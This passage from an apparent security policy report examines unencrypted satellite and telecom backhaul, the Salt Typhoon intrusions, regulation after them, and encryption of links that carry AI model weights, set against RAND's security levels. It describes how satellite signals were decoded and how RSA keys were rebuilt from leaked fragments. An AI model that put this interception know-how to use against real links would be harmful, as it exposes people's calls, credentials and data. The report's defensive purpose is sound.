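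They then searched the Ku band, frequencies commonly used for satellite television and internet, and recorded from every transponder they found. In August 2024 they captured 3 to 10 minutes from each. They repeated the full scan in February 2025 and made longer recordings of some satellites. In total, they collected over 3.7 TB from 411 transponders on 39 satellites, about 14% of the world's Ku-band GEO satellites.

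The second scan found 71 transponders that had not appeared in the first, and 62 of the earlier ones had disappeared. Companies lease capacity for limited periods, so an audit of satellite links can quickly go out of date.

### Turning the signal into packets

Satellite equipment makers wrap internet packets in several layers of their own formats, many of them undocumented. The researchers wrote a program that could decode seven such combinations, five of which no public research had described. It worked in four steps:

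1. It looked for the 10-byte header that starts each frame in DVB-S2, the most common signal format. The header includes a one-byte checksum, which random data would match about once in 256 tries. The program therefore also checked that another valid header appeared where the first one indicated the frame would end.
2. It unpacked the format inside the frame. On 18 transponders, the equipment had swapped every pair of bytes. Many others used a modified version of GSE, a standard format for packing internet data into satellite frames, in which the length field counted two bytes more than the standard specifies.
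3. If it didn't recognise a format, it searched the raw bytes for anything with the version number, length and checksum of an internet packet header.
4. It saved the recovered packets, and the researchers inspected them by hand to work out who was using the link.

They excluded 65 captures of satellite television and tested the program on a 1 MB sample from each of the remaining 346. It recovered internet packets from 238 of them, compared with 52 for GSExtract, the best public tool before it. An unfamiliar format had protected the other 186 links only until someone worked out how to read it, though their operators may have seemed safe from earlier researchers.

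### How often operators turned encryption on

The researchers measured encryption at several layers:

| Protection | Transponders examined | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| MPEG scrambling | Television | About two thirds |
| MPEG scrambling | Other services using MPEG encoding | 10% |
| Encryption of GSE data | Those using GSE | 20% |
| IPsec | Those that yielded internet packets | 6% used it consistently |

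MPEG encoding was designed for video but can also carry internet packets, so both groups in the first two rows could scramble their signals. The television companies were much more likely to do so. They lose money when people watch without paying, whereas a company that sends its own records over a satellite may never learn that someone else has read them.

The IPsec figure corresponds to about 14 of the 238 transponders. The paper doesn't give the count behind its headline finding that half of the links carried cleartext internet traffic, and readers can't calculate it from the rates in the table because those rates cover different groups of transponders.

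"Cleartext" here means that a listener could read the internet packets, though the message inside might still be encrypted. Nearly all the consumer web browsing and app traffic used TLS or QUIC, a newer protocol with similar encryption, so a listener could see the addresses and often the name of the site, but not the page itself. Companies' internal traffic was often readable in full. Browser makers and privacy groups had spent years making encryption the default on the public web, but no similar campaign had reached the programs that companies run on their own networks.

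### T-Mobile and the null cipher

T-Mobile used satellites to connect cell towers in remote areas. A phone encrypts its radio signal only as far as the tower. The researchers found the text of messages, the audio of calls and customers' internet traffic on its way to the towers on three satellite beams.

The calls and texts did have an IPsec layer, but it used a null cipher, the no-encryption setting described earlier. An engineer who checked only whether IPsec was running would have missed that the traffic was unencrypted.

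In a nine-hour recording, the researchers saw the phone numbers of 2,711 users. They took the numbers from the records that accompany calls and messages, so the figure isn't a count of conversations they heard. When they first came across private calls and texts, they stopped recording from those transponders, encrypted the files and consulted lawyers.

The paper doesn't explain why T-Mobile's system used a null cipher. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests one way this can happen. The researchers removed the encryption and authentication preferences for call signalling from a test phone, and the phone's home operator still let it connect. If the network accepts whatever the phone proposes, a wrong setting at one end can turn off encryption without interrupting the service.

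### KPU's backup link

KPU Telecommunications, a company in Alaska, used a VPN to protect its internet telephone traffic. One of its customers had a backup satellite link that came on only when the main link was down. The researchers intercepted unencrypted call signalling on this backup link. KPU found that the VPN unexpectedly ended at the satellite modem, so the modem broadcast the data unencrypted.

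Testing the main link would not have found this fault. KPU would have had to switch to the backup and inspect the signal leaving the modem, or run the VPN all the way to a machine at the far end of the satellite link.

### Walmart-Mexico's logins

Walmart-Mexico's internal traffic appeared on three beams. Employees or programs logged in to its inventory system over telnet, an old protocol that sends everything, including passwords, as plain text. Stock records, prices and sales data travelled over FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. The researchers also saw internal emails.

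Encrypting the satellite link would have made all of this unreadable at the dish. But the passwords would still have been readable elsewhere on the company's network, so Walmart-Mexico also had reason to replace telnet with a protocol that encrypts the login.

### Other exposed networks

AT&T's Mexican network exposed 710 users' phone numbers in 30 minutes, along with their internet traffic and some of the keys that phones and towers use to protect their radio connection. Someone near the tower might also be able to use such a key to decrypt the radio signal. A two-minute recording of links belonging to TelMex, a Mexican telephone company, contained 142 voice conversations.

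The researchers also found the locations and maintenance records of Mexican military aircraft and ships, and repair orders from Mexico's state electricity company that included customers' names and addresses. Ships owned by the US military encrypted some traffic with IPsec or TLS, but also sent unencrypted packets that revealed the ships' names.

On one in-flight Wi-Fi link, a faulty device was apparently leaking parts of its memory into network packets. These included the ends of two RSA private keys. An RSA key is built from two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and a listener who has both can reconstruct it. The fragments did not contain either prime, but they did contain a related number, *d*, which satisfies

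*e* × *d* − 1 = *k* × (*q* − 1)

Here *e* is a public number that is nearly always 65,537, and *k* is an unknown whole number no larger than *e*. The researchers tried every possible *k* until the equation gave a prime *q*. They needed a slower method to find *p*, but they recovered both private keys in full. They don't know what the keys protected. Earlier researchers had seen the same partial key and blamed a poor signal for the missing bytes.

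### Why operators leave encryption off

Most satellite terminals can encrypt traffic. Zhang and colleagues asked companies in the industry why so many links are unencrypted, and the answers show how reselling obscures who is responsible. A satellite owner may lease capacity to a provider, which sells a service to another company, which sells it to the final customer. The customer usually decides whether to turn encryption on, but may not know that it is off. The vendors the researchers interviewed knew of no tool for auditing the security of their own satellite backhaul.

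Some manufacturers charge an extra licence fee for encryption. Encryption also uses power, and remote terminals that run on solar panels may not have much to spare. Panasonic, which provides in-flight internet, told the researchers that encryption could reduce a link's capacity by 20 to 30%.

Some operators leave traffic unencrypted on purpose. Emergency telephone services may do so because a call that fails when the keys don't match is worse than one that someone overhears. Network providers also said that encryption made faults impossible to troubleshoot. Past US limits on exporting strong cryptography had an effect too, because manufacturers responded by selling encryption as a separate add-on.

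Several of the organisations had intended to encrypt their traffic, but a software update or a configuration mistake had turned encryption off. Their systems failed open, meaning they kept sending data unencrypted, and the organisations didn't notice until outside researchers picked up the traffic with a satellite dish.

These explanations come mostly from conversations with vendors, so it's unclear how many links each one accounts for. Cost can't have been decisive for T-Mobile, which turned on encryption soon after the researchers reported the problem.

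### What encryption costs a phone call

The paper estimates that IPsec can add 20 to 30 bytes to each packet. This matters much more for voice than for files, because voice packets are small. A common way of compressing speech, which TelMex used, can produce 20 bytes every 20 milliseconds. The usual headers add 40 bytes, for a packet of 60. The increase is then:

- 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 33%
- 30 ÷ 60 = 50%

At 50 packets a second, one direction of a call grows from 24 kbit/s to between 32 and 36 kbit/s. A 10 Mbit/s link that could carry 416 calls would then carry only 312 to 277, a loss of 25 to 33%. Common IPsec tunnels can add more than 50 bytes, nearly doubling the packet's size.

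For a 1,500-byte packet, typical of a large file transfer, 20 to 30 bytes is an increase of only 1.3 to 2%.

Lost compression may explain Panasonic's estimate better than packet headers, which are probably too small to account for it. Headers of 30 bytes would take up 20% of a link's capacity only if packets averaged 120 bytes, and passengers' web pages and videos mostly arrive in larger packets. On one in-flight link, about 60% of the packets used a proprietary format that appeared to compress traffic, and encrypted data doesn't compress. A terminal that does the encryption itself can compress the data first and avoid much of this loss. Panasonic gave its estimate in conversation, and the researchers didn't test it.

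### What the dish missed

A dish in California can't receive satellites over Europe, Africa or most of Asia. Many of the satellites within reach served Mexico, so the large number of Mexican organisations among the cases doesn't show that they are more careless than others. The researchers also left out the Ka and C bands, which carry other GEO traffic.

The researchers received only the signal from hubs to terminals, so on a call through a remote cell tower they would usually have heard the person at the far end but not the person near the tower. A recording of 3 to 10 minutes could also miss services that were idle at the time, including backup links like KPU's.

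The researchers sometimes had trouble telling whether data was encrypted. Some GSE packets contained random-looking data in multiples of 16 bytes, the block size of the AES cipher. They took this as a sign of encryption, since compressed data would vary more in length, but they couldn't confirm it. Other links may have looked encrypted when they weren't secure. DVB-S2 has a scrambling mode that makes data look random, and operators reportedly often leave its key at the default value of zero.

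The program also found no internet packets on 108 of the 346 transponders without television. Some of these links were probably encrypted, but others may have used formats the researchers hadn't worked out, so the share of readable links could be higher than they reported. They counted transponders, not data or companies, so their results don't show what proportion of satellite traffic is unencrypted.

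Even with these limits, the T-Mobile, Walmart-Mexico and KPU cases are solid evidence, because all three organisations dealt with the researchers directly and later fixed the problem. The percentages are less certain, especially as estimates for the rest of the world.

### Who fixed the problem

The researchers spent months identifying the owners of the traffic and finding someone to tell. They turned down rewards from companies that required them to keep the findings secret.

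| Organisation | When the researchers reported the problem | Fix confirmed by a new scan |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | 19 December 2024 | Yes |
| US military | December 2024 | None reported |
| Walmart-Mexico | 14 January 2025 | Yes |
| AT&T | 10 February 2025 | None reported |
| Mexican government, TelMex and three banks | 4 April 2025, through Mexico's computer emergency team | None reported |
| Intelsat | 11 May 2025 | None reported |
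| Panasonic Avionics | 12 May 2025 | None reported |
| WiBo, a Mexican internet provider | 8 July 2025 | None reported |
| KPU | 20 July 2025 | Yes |

The researchers needed permission to scan again, so an organisation marked "none reported" may still have acted. UC San Diego notes that several vendors said they were moving to encrypted links. Panasonic told the researchers that it relies on passengers' apps to use TLS.

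Most of the organisations moved quickly, but some owners of critical infrastructure in the US had not yet added encryption, according to a WIRED report carried in the University of Maryland's *Study Finds Widespread Eavesdropping Risks in Geostationary Satellite Communications*. The researchers had alerted these owners more recently and didn't name them. Aaron Schulman, one of the paper's authors, told WIRED that the operators "just really didn't think anyone would look up".

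Two members of the team presented the work again on 28 December 2025, at a hacker conference in Germany. In the abstract of their talk, *Don't look up* (Heninger and Dai, 2025), they promised some previously unannounced results but didn't describe them. UC San Diego reported that the team planned to study other kinds of satellites and might place antennas elsewhere in the United States. The researchers have also published their software, which makes it easier for companies to check their own links and for others to eavesdrop on them.

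*The Satellite Encryption Gap*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that the US should require encryption for sensitive satellite traffic and that manufacturers should turn it on by default in new terminals. It points out that existing federal measures mostly cover the government's own space systems, although private companies account for most space activity.

The institute also treats the survey as evidence that operators don't encrypt the commands that control satellites, but Zhang and colleagues examined customers' data, not those commands. The distinction affects how hard the problem is to fix. Satellite companies told the White House that adding security to satellites already in orbit is very difficult, but a GEO satellite that only repeats a signal can carry encrypted data without any changes. T-Mobile, Walmart-Mexico and KPU could all solve the problem on the ground.

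### Whether low-orbit services are safer

Low-orbit networks such as SpaceX's Starlink use many satellites that move quickly across the sky, so an eavesdropper needs more complicated equipment than a television dish. The researchers understood that these links were encrypted but had not verified it, according to UC San Diego. The flaw they found at T-Mobile did not affect its newer service over Starlink.

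Traffic on low-orbit satellite networks is not always encrypted. In a large recording of traffic from Iridium, an older low-orbit network, 88.5% of the frames were unencrypted, and some exposed passwords and locations. An interception method that researchers published in 2015 still worked on Globalstar, another low-orbit service, in 2024.

Passing data between satellites can keep it off cables in countries the sender doesn't trust. *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)* (2026), which proposes a design for routing traffic this way, cites the risk of eavesdropping on radio links as a reason to encrypt data inside the satellite network too. A company using any satellite service can protect its data, regardless of how the provider handles it, by encrypting it before it reaches the terminal.

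### Satellite links and AI developers

None of the organisations that Zhang and colleagues named is an AI developer, and they didn't report finding model weights or evaluation data. But they withheld the names of some organisations they were still trying to reach, and their survey wasn't designed to find out which companies use satellites, so their findings don't rule out that an AI developer sends sensitive data this way.

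Sending a large model over one of these links would be slow. The researchers found 73 transponders wide enough to carry more than 100 Mbit/s, and at 100 Mbit/s a terabyte takes most of a day. A data centre with fibre connections has little reason to send models by satellite routinely, but it might keep a satellite link as a backup for managing its machines. That link would need the same check that would have caught KPU's mistake.

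AI developers' employees and contractors are more likely than their data centres to send traffic over satellites. An employee may work over in-flight Wi-Fi, and a contractor may live where the nearest cell tower depends on satellite backhaul. TLS would hide the contents of their files and prompts. But if the developer sends login codes by text message, a listener could read the codes on an unencrypted backhaul link like T-Mobile's. The attacker would also need the user's password and would have to use the code before it expired. Developers can avoid this risk by using hardware security keys instead of texted codes.

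A satellite listener could also try the packet-size attacks described in the previous section. A model's answers travel towards the user, which is the direction a single dish can receive over the widest area. Compression and delays on the satellite link might make the pattern of packet sizes harder to recognise, but the researchers did not test this.

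## Telecom intrusions and how far these cases apply to AI links

T-Mobile's satellite links carried calls and texts under a null cipher. Mobile standards require base stations to support encryption on backhaul but let each operator decide whether to use it, so such mistakes are possible. The Chinese intrusions known as Salt Typhoon exposed a different weakness. The intruders worked from inside carriers' networks, where much of the traffic is readable even if the links are encrypted. Some AI links have one or both of these problems.

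### What mobile standards require

3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies, writes the technical rules for mobile networks. Two kinds of traffic travel between the base station, the radio equipment at a cell tower, and the operator's core network. The user plane carries what customers send and receive, and the control plane carries the signalling that sets up calls and hands phones from one tower to the next.

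3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026) has separate rules for each connection:

| Connection | What it joins | What the equipment must support | Whether the operator must use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Base station and core, for signalling | IPsec and DTLS, a relative of TLS | Operator decides |
| N3 | Base station and core, for user data | IPsec | Operator decides |
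| Xn | Two base stations | IPsec, plus DTLS for signalling | Operator decides |
| N4 and N9 | Machines inside the core | IPsec | Yes, unless something else protects the link, such as physical security |

The rules for N3 require operators to protect user data against eavesdropping, tampering and replay, but a note underneath makes the use of cryptography "an operator's decision". The two are consistent only if guarded buildings and cables count as protection. Under the same note, when a base station is in a physically secured environment, that environment also includes other nodes and links. The rules give no test for how far it extends, so operators must judge whether a cable under miles of public road qualifies.

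In practice, it is mainly manufacturers who have to implement IPsec, by building it into their equipment. An operator can buy a compliant base station and never turn encryption on, just as a cloud customer can buy a MACsec-capable line and leave MACsec off. The same notes appear in the previous release of the standard, in 3GPP's *Security procedures for non-service based interfaces*.

3GPP makes IPsec mandatory between security domains, which are networks under different management, and optional within one. Mobile backhaul doesn't exactly match either case, according to *IP Layer Protection*, a textbook chapter from Safari Books Online. An operator may own the equipment at both ends of a link but rent the fibre between them from another company. *Security in LTE backhauling*, a paper from NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, distinguishes trusted from untrusted networks but offers its scenarios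 only as guidelines that operators can use to set their own requirements.

### What operators do

Few operators encrypt user data on backhaul, according to Commsrisk's *The Privacy Risk with Satellite Backhaul*, an article by two security consultants. Many encrypt only the signalling, and some encrypt nothing. The consultants don't give numbers for how common each choice is.

They give several reasons for these choices. Signalling is more sensitive because it can reach deep into the core network, and there is much less of it to encrypt. Apps and websites already encrypt most user data. They also write that tapping a fibre usually interrupts service and that microwave links between tall buildings are hard to intercept.

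These arguments are weaker for some traffic. No app encrypts ordinary calls and texts, which is why the satellite researchers could hear and read them. An operator will discover a tap from an interruption only by investigating it instead of treating it as a routine fault. Watching for interruptions also doesn't protect against someone who controls a router and can copy traffic without touching the cable. Commsrisk itself recommends encrypting both user data and signalling on satellite links, where the backhaul clearly can't be trusted.

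IPsec can also cause faults that discourage operators from using it. It numbers each packet so that the receiver can reject repeats. The receiver keeps track of only a recent range of numbers, commonly 64, and discards any packet that has fallen further behind. If routers let phone calls overtake downloads, some of the download packets may arrive too late. On a full 10 Gbit/s link with 1,500-byte packets, the margin is small:

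- 10 × 10⁹ ÷ (1,500 × 8) ≈ 833,000 packets per second
- 64 ÷ 833,000 ≈ 77 microseconds

3GPP recommends a separate IPsec connection for each class of traffic, which prevents packets in one class from pushing those in another outside the range that IPsec's replay protection accepts. An operator who skipped this step might see downloads slow down, blame encryption and turn it off.

Even when IPsec works, its protection may end at a security gateway at the edge of the core. An attacker can also disrupt traffic without decrypting it. Safari Books Online's *Protection of the Backhaul* gives the example of a router with a corrupted routing table, which may send encrypted packets to the wrong place.

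### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the cybersecurity industry's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Its intrusions into American telecom companies became public in September 2024. In November, the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

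That last category may have been especially useful to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show whom American investigators were watching. The other targets reportedly included Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president (Federal News Network, *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack*, 2025).

SecurityWeek named Verizon, AT&T, Lumen and T-Mobile among the carriers the campaign targeted. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecom companies, later said the attackers had infiltrated at least eight US communications companies, in a campaign that affected dozens of countries.

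The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries endorsed that August. It dates the activity to at least 2021 and links it to three Chinese companies that supply the country's intelligence services. The agencies say this activity only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so the advisory may include some intrusions by other groups.

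The intruders concentrated on three kinds of router. Backbone routers carry traffic across a carrier's network, provider edge routers connect the carrier to its customers, and customer edge routers sit at the customers' end of those connections. The intruders often changed a router's settings to keep long-term access. They also used trusted connections between networks to move from one to another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) mentioned connections between providers in particular.

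The attacks exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

It isn't clear whether carriers have removed the intruders. In *The FCC's New ID Rule is a Gift to America's Adversaries*, Doyle quotes the FBI as calling the hack "still very much ongoing". However, this is a second-hand quotation in an opinion piece, and Doyle founded a carrier that markets itself as secure.

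### Why US agencies recommended end-to-end encryption

Encrypting every backhaul link would have done little to stop these thefts. IPsec would protect a call that passed through a compromised router on its way from the tower to the security gateway. But carriers have to handle ordinary calls and texts in readable form in the core, so an intruder there could get them. Carriers also create call records, and encrypting a call doesn't remove the record of who made it.

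End-to-end encryption avoids the problem with calls and texts because only the users' devices hold the keys. A compromised carrier can then see that a phone is sending data to a messaging service, but it can't read the messages.

In December 2024, CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* for telecom engineers. They recommended using end-to-end encryption "to the maximum extent possible", encrypting connections for logs, and ending the use of plaintext protocols such as telnet and FTP. They also advised operators to store router settings centrally, compare them with the settings in use and raise an alert when anything changes. These checks could also reveal that someone had turned encryption off.

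Two weeks later, CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications and to assume that someone could intercept or alter anything they sent from a mobile device. When Apple's encrypted messaging service is unavailable, an iPhone may send the message as an ordinary text, which is an example of a system that fails open. CISA recommended that iPhone users turn off the setting that allows this.

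CISA also advised against receiving login codes by text, since an intruder in a carrier's network can read them. Adding a safer method isn't enough if text codes remain active, and some services still use them for account recovery. AI developers should check for this too, because an attacker who can't defeat an administrator's security key might try account recovery instead.

The guidance discourages personal VPNs, on the grounds that they simply move the risk from the internet provider to the VPN company. An AI developer faces a similar problem when it encrypts a link only as far as another company's gateway.

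### The FCC's ruling and its withdrawal

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted a ruling that telecom carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against interception. It based the ruling on section 105 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law that requires carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that only authorised interceptions take place, and the FCC reasoned that they must therefore prevent unauthorised interception by anyone.

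The ruling took effect immediately. Under it, a carrier was unlikely to meet its duty without basic practices such as multifactor authentication, limits on each employee's access and replacement of default passwords. Failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach that duty. When the FCC later described the ruling, the practices it quoted did not include link encryption. A broad duty to prevent interception might still have covered a carrier that broadcast unencrypted calls by satellite, but the FCC never tested this.

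At the same time, the FCC proposed rules that would have required a much wider group of companies, including satellite providers, to maintain cybersecurity plans and take reasonable measures to protect confidentiality.

Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling in February 2025, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the request. On 20 November the FCC, under new leadership, voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules. It argued that a law about allowing wiretaps in one part of a network could not govern how carriers managed the rest. It also objected that the previous commissioners had adopted the ruling without public comment, and thought working with carriers would be more effective.

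The associations' *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (USTelecom, 2025) welcomed the vote and called the old requirements "prescriptive and counterproductive". Gomez disagreed in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), arguing that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies have to fix their weaknesses.

Voluntary measures may not be enough, even if the FCC's legal argument is right. Carriers had promised faster security updates, tighter access controls, more active searches for intruders and fewer unnecessary outbound connections. These would make another intrusion like Salt Typhoon harder, but the industry described them as steps that providers had taken "where practical and commensurate with the risk", which leaves each company to decide what applies. The FCC's summary of these promises doesn't mention encrypting backhaul, so operators can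 still choose whether to do so, as 3GPP allows.

### Since November 2025

American regulators and lawmakers have mostly kept to voluntary measures and narrow rules. In January 2026, the FCC published advice on preventing ransomware, which Mondaq's *FCC Urges Communications Providers To Strengthen Ransomware Defenses* describes as best practices with no new requirements. The advice's eight main recommendations do not include encryption in transit.

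In June, the FCC approved binding rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables. According to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026), some cable companies can avoid a national security review by certifying that they meet high security standards. Undersea cables matter to AI developers because they carry data between cloud regions on different continents.

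On 24 September, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. The bill would create a working group of telecom companies, suppliers and security experts to help develop best practices, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Companies could choose to seek certification, which *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as independent. An independent auditor might notice that encryption was off, but only at companies that volunteered and only if the best practices called for encryption.

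Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported in November 2026 that the government had received a warning four years earlier of a "perilous" situation in the telecom sector. This warning is probably the unclassified 2022 report that Warner and Senator Ron Wyden had been pressing the Department of Homeland Security to release.

Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* describes an investigation by the House Select Committee on China. The committee found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had a physical presence in the United States after losing permission to provide telecom services, because the FCC had never made them remove their equipment from data centres owned by other companies. It concluded that gaps like this may have helped Salt Typhoon get into US telecom networks. The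 FCC was reportedly preparing to ban Chinese-made data centre components.

Dedicated lines into clouds often connect to the cloud provider's equipment in data centres owned by other companies. The committee's findings, as reported, don't involve any AI developer's line, but they are a reason to ask who else has equipment in the building where a line ends.

### Four questions about five kinds of link

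Four questions help show how closely an AI link resembles the telecom cases: who can reach the signal, who has to turn on encryption, whether anyone notices when it is off, and what encryption costs.

| Link | Who can reach the signal | Who must turn encryption on | Who notices when it is off | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite backhaul | Anyone with a suitable dish in the coverage area | Usually the final customer | Often nobody, since the service keeps working | Sometimes a licence fee; 33 to 50% more data for a compressed call, about 2% for large packets |
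| Carrier's fibre | Someone who gets to the cable or controls a router | The carrier for its own traffic; the tenant on leased fibre | Whoever checks the settings or inspects the traffic | Equipment at both ends, key management and slightly larger packets |
| Large cloud provider's backbone | Someone who gets to the cable or controls the provider's equipment | The provider, which has already done so | The provider; customers have no setting to check | No work for the customer |
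| Dedicated line into a cloud | Someone who gets to the cable or controls equipment along the route | The customer | The customer, if it checks | A compatible router, matching keys and about 2% more data with 1,500-byte frames |
| GPU cluster | People in the building and administrators of its servers and switches | The operator or developer, if the hardware allows it | Someone who runs a test for it | About 1 to 3% of output for serving and 11 to 24% more time for training, measured within one server |

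GPU clusters and satellite backhaul both usually run unencrypted, and both work normally that way. The main difference is who can reach the signal. GPU clusters are in guarded buildings, so their security depends heavily on the guards and administrators.

### Where AI links resemble telecom links

Mobile operators leave backhaul unencrypted because they trust private links, as Google did before the NSA tapped its fibre. A developer that leases fibre or a dedicated line may trust it in the same way, and people who run PyTorch or vLLM on a cluster with the default settings also trust the cluster's network.

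Responsibility for encryption is also divided similarly in telecom networks and AI links. In a mobile network, the manufacturer builds IPsec into the base station, the operator decides whether to use it, and a third company may own the cable. On a dedicated line, the provider, the customer and sometimes a partner each control part of the connection. Each company can do what its contract requires while part of the route remains unencrypted. The same can happen with rented GPU clusters, because the developer chooses the software but the operator chooses the network.

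The telecom cases most closely resemble AI links in that encryption can fail silently on both. A dedicated line with AWS's default MACsec setting, or a log collector with TLS turned off, can keep sending data in plaintext, as KPU's backup satellite link did.

A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, as television companies do with their satellite signals. Logs could end up with weaker protection, because the developer has less to lose commercially if one leaks and might never find out about the leak.

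Salt Typhoon's focus on edge routers matters most for dedicated lines and for training across several sites. In both cases, valuable data may pass through the same few devices for weeks, and MACsec leaves it readable inside each one.

### Where the comparison fails

The satellite researchers could scan hundreds of transponders from one roof. Fibre doesn't broadcast its signal, so an attacker has to find and reach each cable or break into its equipment. This requirement is a strong defence for a GPU cluster in a building the developer owns, but a weaker one for a long-distance cable.

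The same obscurity can let a mistake last longer. Outside researchers told T-Mobile that its calls were unencrypted. They couldn't legally have tapped a private fibre to find the same fault, so it might have gone unnoticed there for years.

The telecom cases apply least to the large clouds' backbones, because AWS, Google and Microsoft control both ends of each link and encrypt the traffic automatically, often in hardware. This reasoning doesn't cover smaller GPU clouds that don't state whether they encrypt links between sites, or fibre that a developer leases directly.

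Cloud customers can also check more than satellite customers could. They can look at the MACsec settings on a dedicated line and at AWS's logs of traffic between virtual machines. But neither covers the provider's backbone or the specialized networks between GPUs, and the logs help only if someone reads them or sets an alert.

AI developers can also fix the problem more easily than phone companies can. A carrier has to connect calls between any two phones, including old ones, and the law requires it to be able to wiretap those calls. When a developer copies weights between its own sites, it controls both ends, and nobody in between needs to read the file. It can encrypt the file before sending it and keep the key off the routers along the route, which would protect the file from both a cable tap and an intrusion like Salt Typhoon's.

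That works less well for prompts and gradients, which machines have to process on arrival. The links that carry them need fast encryption in the network card or the chip.

The telecom cases are most useful as a guide to dedicated lines and leased fibre, where a long, exposed route can go unencrypted because its users assume it is private. They provide little evidence of how well the large clouds protect their backbones. For GPU clusters, they are a good reason to test whether encryption is on, but they don't show that outsiders can easily get at the traffic.

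### No known measurement of AI links

There is no known public measurement of how much traffic AI developers encrypt on their internal links. The studies described earlier measured satellite links, the patterns in encrypted answers and the speed of encrypted GPUs. Cloud providers' documents describe defaults but don't show how often customers turn on optional protections.

An outsider would need the developer's permission to fill this gap, but an auditor working with the developer could do it. The auditor could repeat the pattern test described for GPU networks on each kind of link, including on backup routes and after deliberately making the keys fail.

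A single percentage would be a poor way to report the results. Suppose a developer has 1,000 GPU servers, each with eight unencrypted 400 Gbit/s connections, and one encrypted 800 Gbit/s link to another site. If every connection is full, the encrypted share of the traffic is:

800 ÷ (1,000 × 8 × 400 + 800) ≈ 0.025%

The developer would appear to encrypt almost nothing, even though it encrypts everything it sends to the other site. Turning off encryption on that link would barely change the total, but it would let a wiretapper outside the building copy the weights. An auditor would therefore need to report each kind of link separately, along with what it carries and who can reach it.

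## Security standards and developers' own commitments

Most links work just as well without encryption, so a developer is more likely to turn it on when a customer, a standard or its own public promise requires it. RAND's 2024 report on model weights gives AI companies a detailed benchmark, but it is only advice. Government and industry standards carry more force, because customers can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet them. But these standards were mostly written for ordinary business and government data, and several accept a guarded building or cable in place of encryption.

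### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted security measures into five levels by the kind of attacker they should stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds for weights on the move |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption on untrusted networks |
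| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No plaintext weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for each full copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing and a hardware cap on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on an isolated network or inside special tamper-proof devices |

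SL1 requires at least 128-bit encryption for weights crossing an untrusted network such as the internet. The developer decides which networks to trust, so a company that trusted its private fibre, as Google did before 2013, could send weights between its buildings in plaintext and still comply.

SL2 removes that choice. Under the rule in RAND's detailed appendix, "plaintext weights are not transported over public or unencrypted channels". The summary table omits the word "plaintext", so its version would keep even encrypted weights off the internet, but the appendix is probably the better guide. A separate SL2 measure is that all other communications on the company's network should be encrypted by default, with protocols such as HTTPS and SSH (a standard way of logging in to remote machines).

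It is unclear whether SL2, the second-lowest level, covers the network between GPUs. Training software often sends shares of the weights between servers in plaintext. A literal reading of the rule would forbid this, and many large training clusters would then fail SL2. RAND may have meant the rule to apply only when weights are moved from one place to another. Its examples of encrypted protocols support this narrower reading, since GPUs don't use any of them to exchange weights.

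SL3 adds limits on who can copy the weights, which matter because an encrypted link protects data in transit whether or not the copy was authorised. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. No outside service may have access to the weights, and a developer that stores them in a cloud must use a network dedicated to sensitive data.

SL4 requires confidential computing "when available", under strict conditions. The protected hardware must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. Only audited, signed code may run there, and that code may output the model's answers but not its weights. The hardware must also resist physical attack, and RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's threat models still excluded physical attacks in March 2026. Turning on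 an NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode is therefore not enough to meet SL4.

The cap on outgoing data at SL4 would be hard to comply with. RAND suggests 5% of the weights' size per year, or 50 GB for a one-terabyte model. At four bytes per token, that allows each protected installation about 400 tokens a second, which one busy server could exceed. Compressing the text would help, but a popular service would still need many separate installations. The experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

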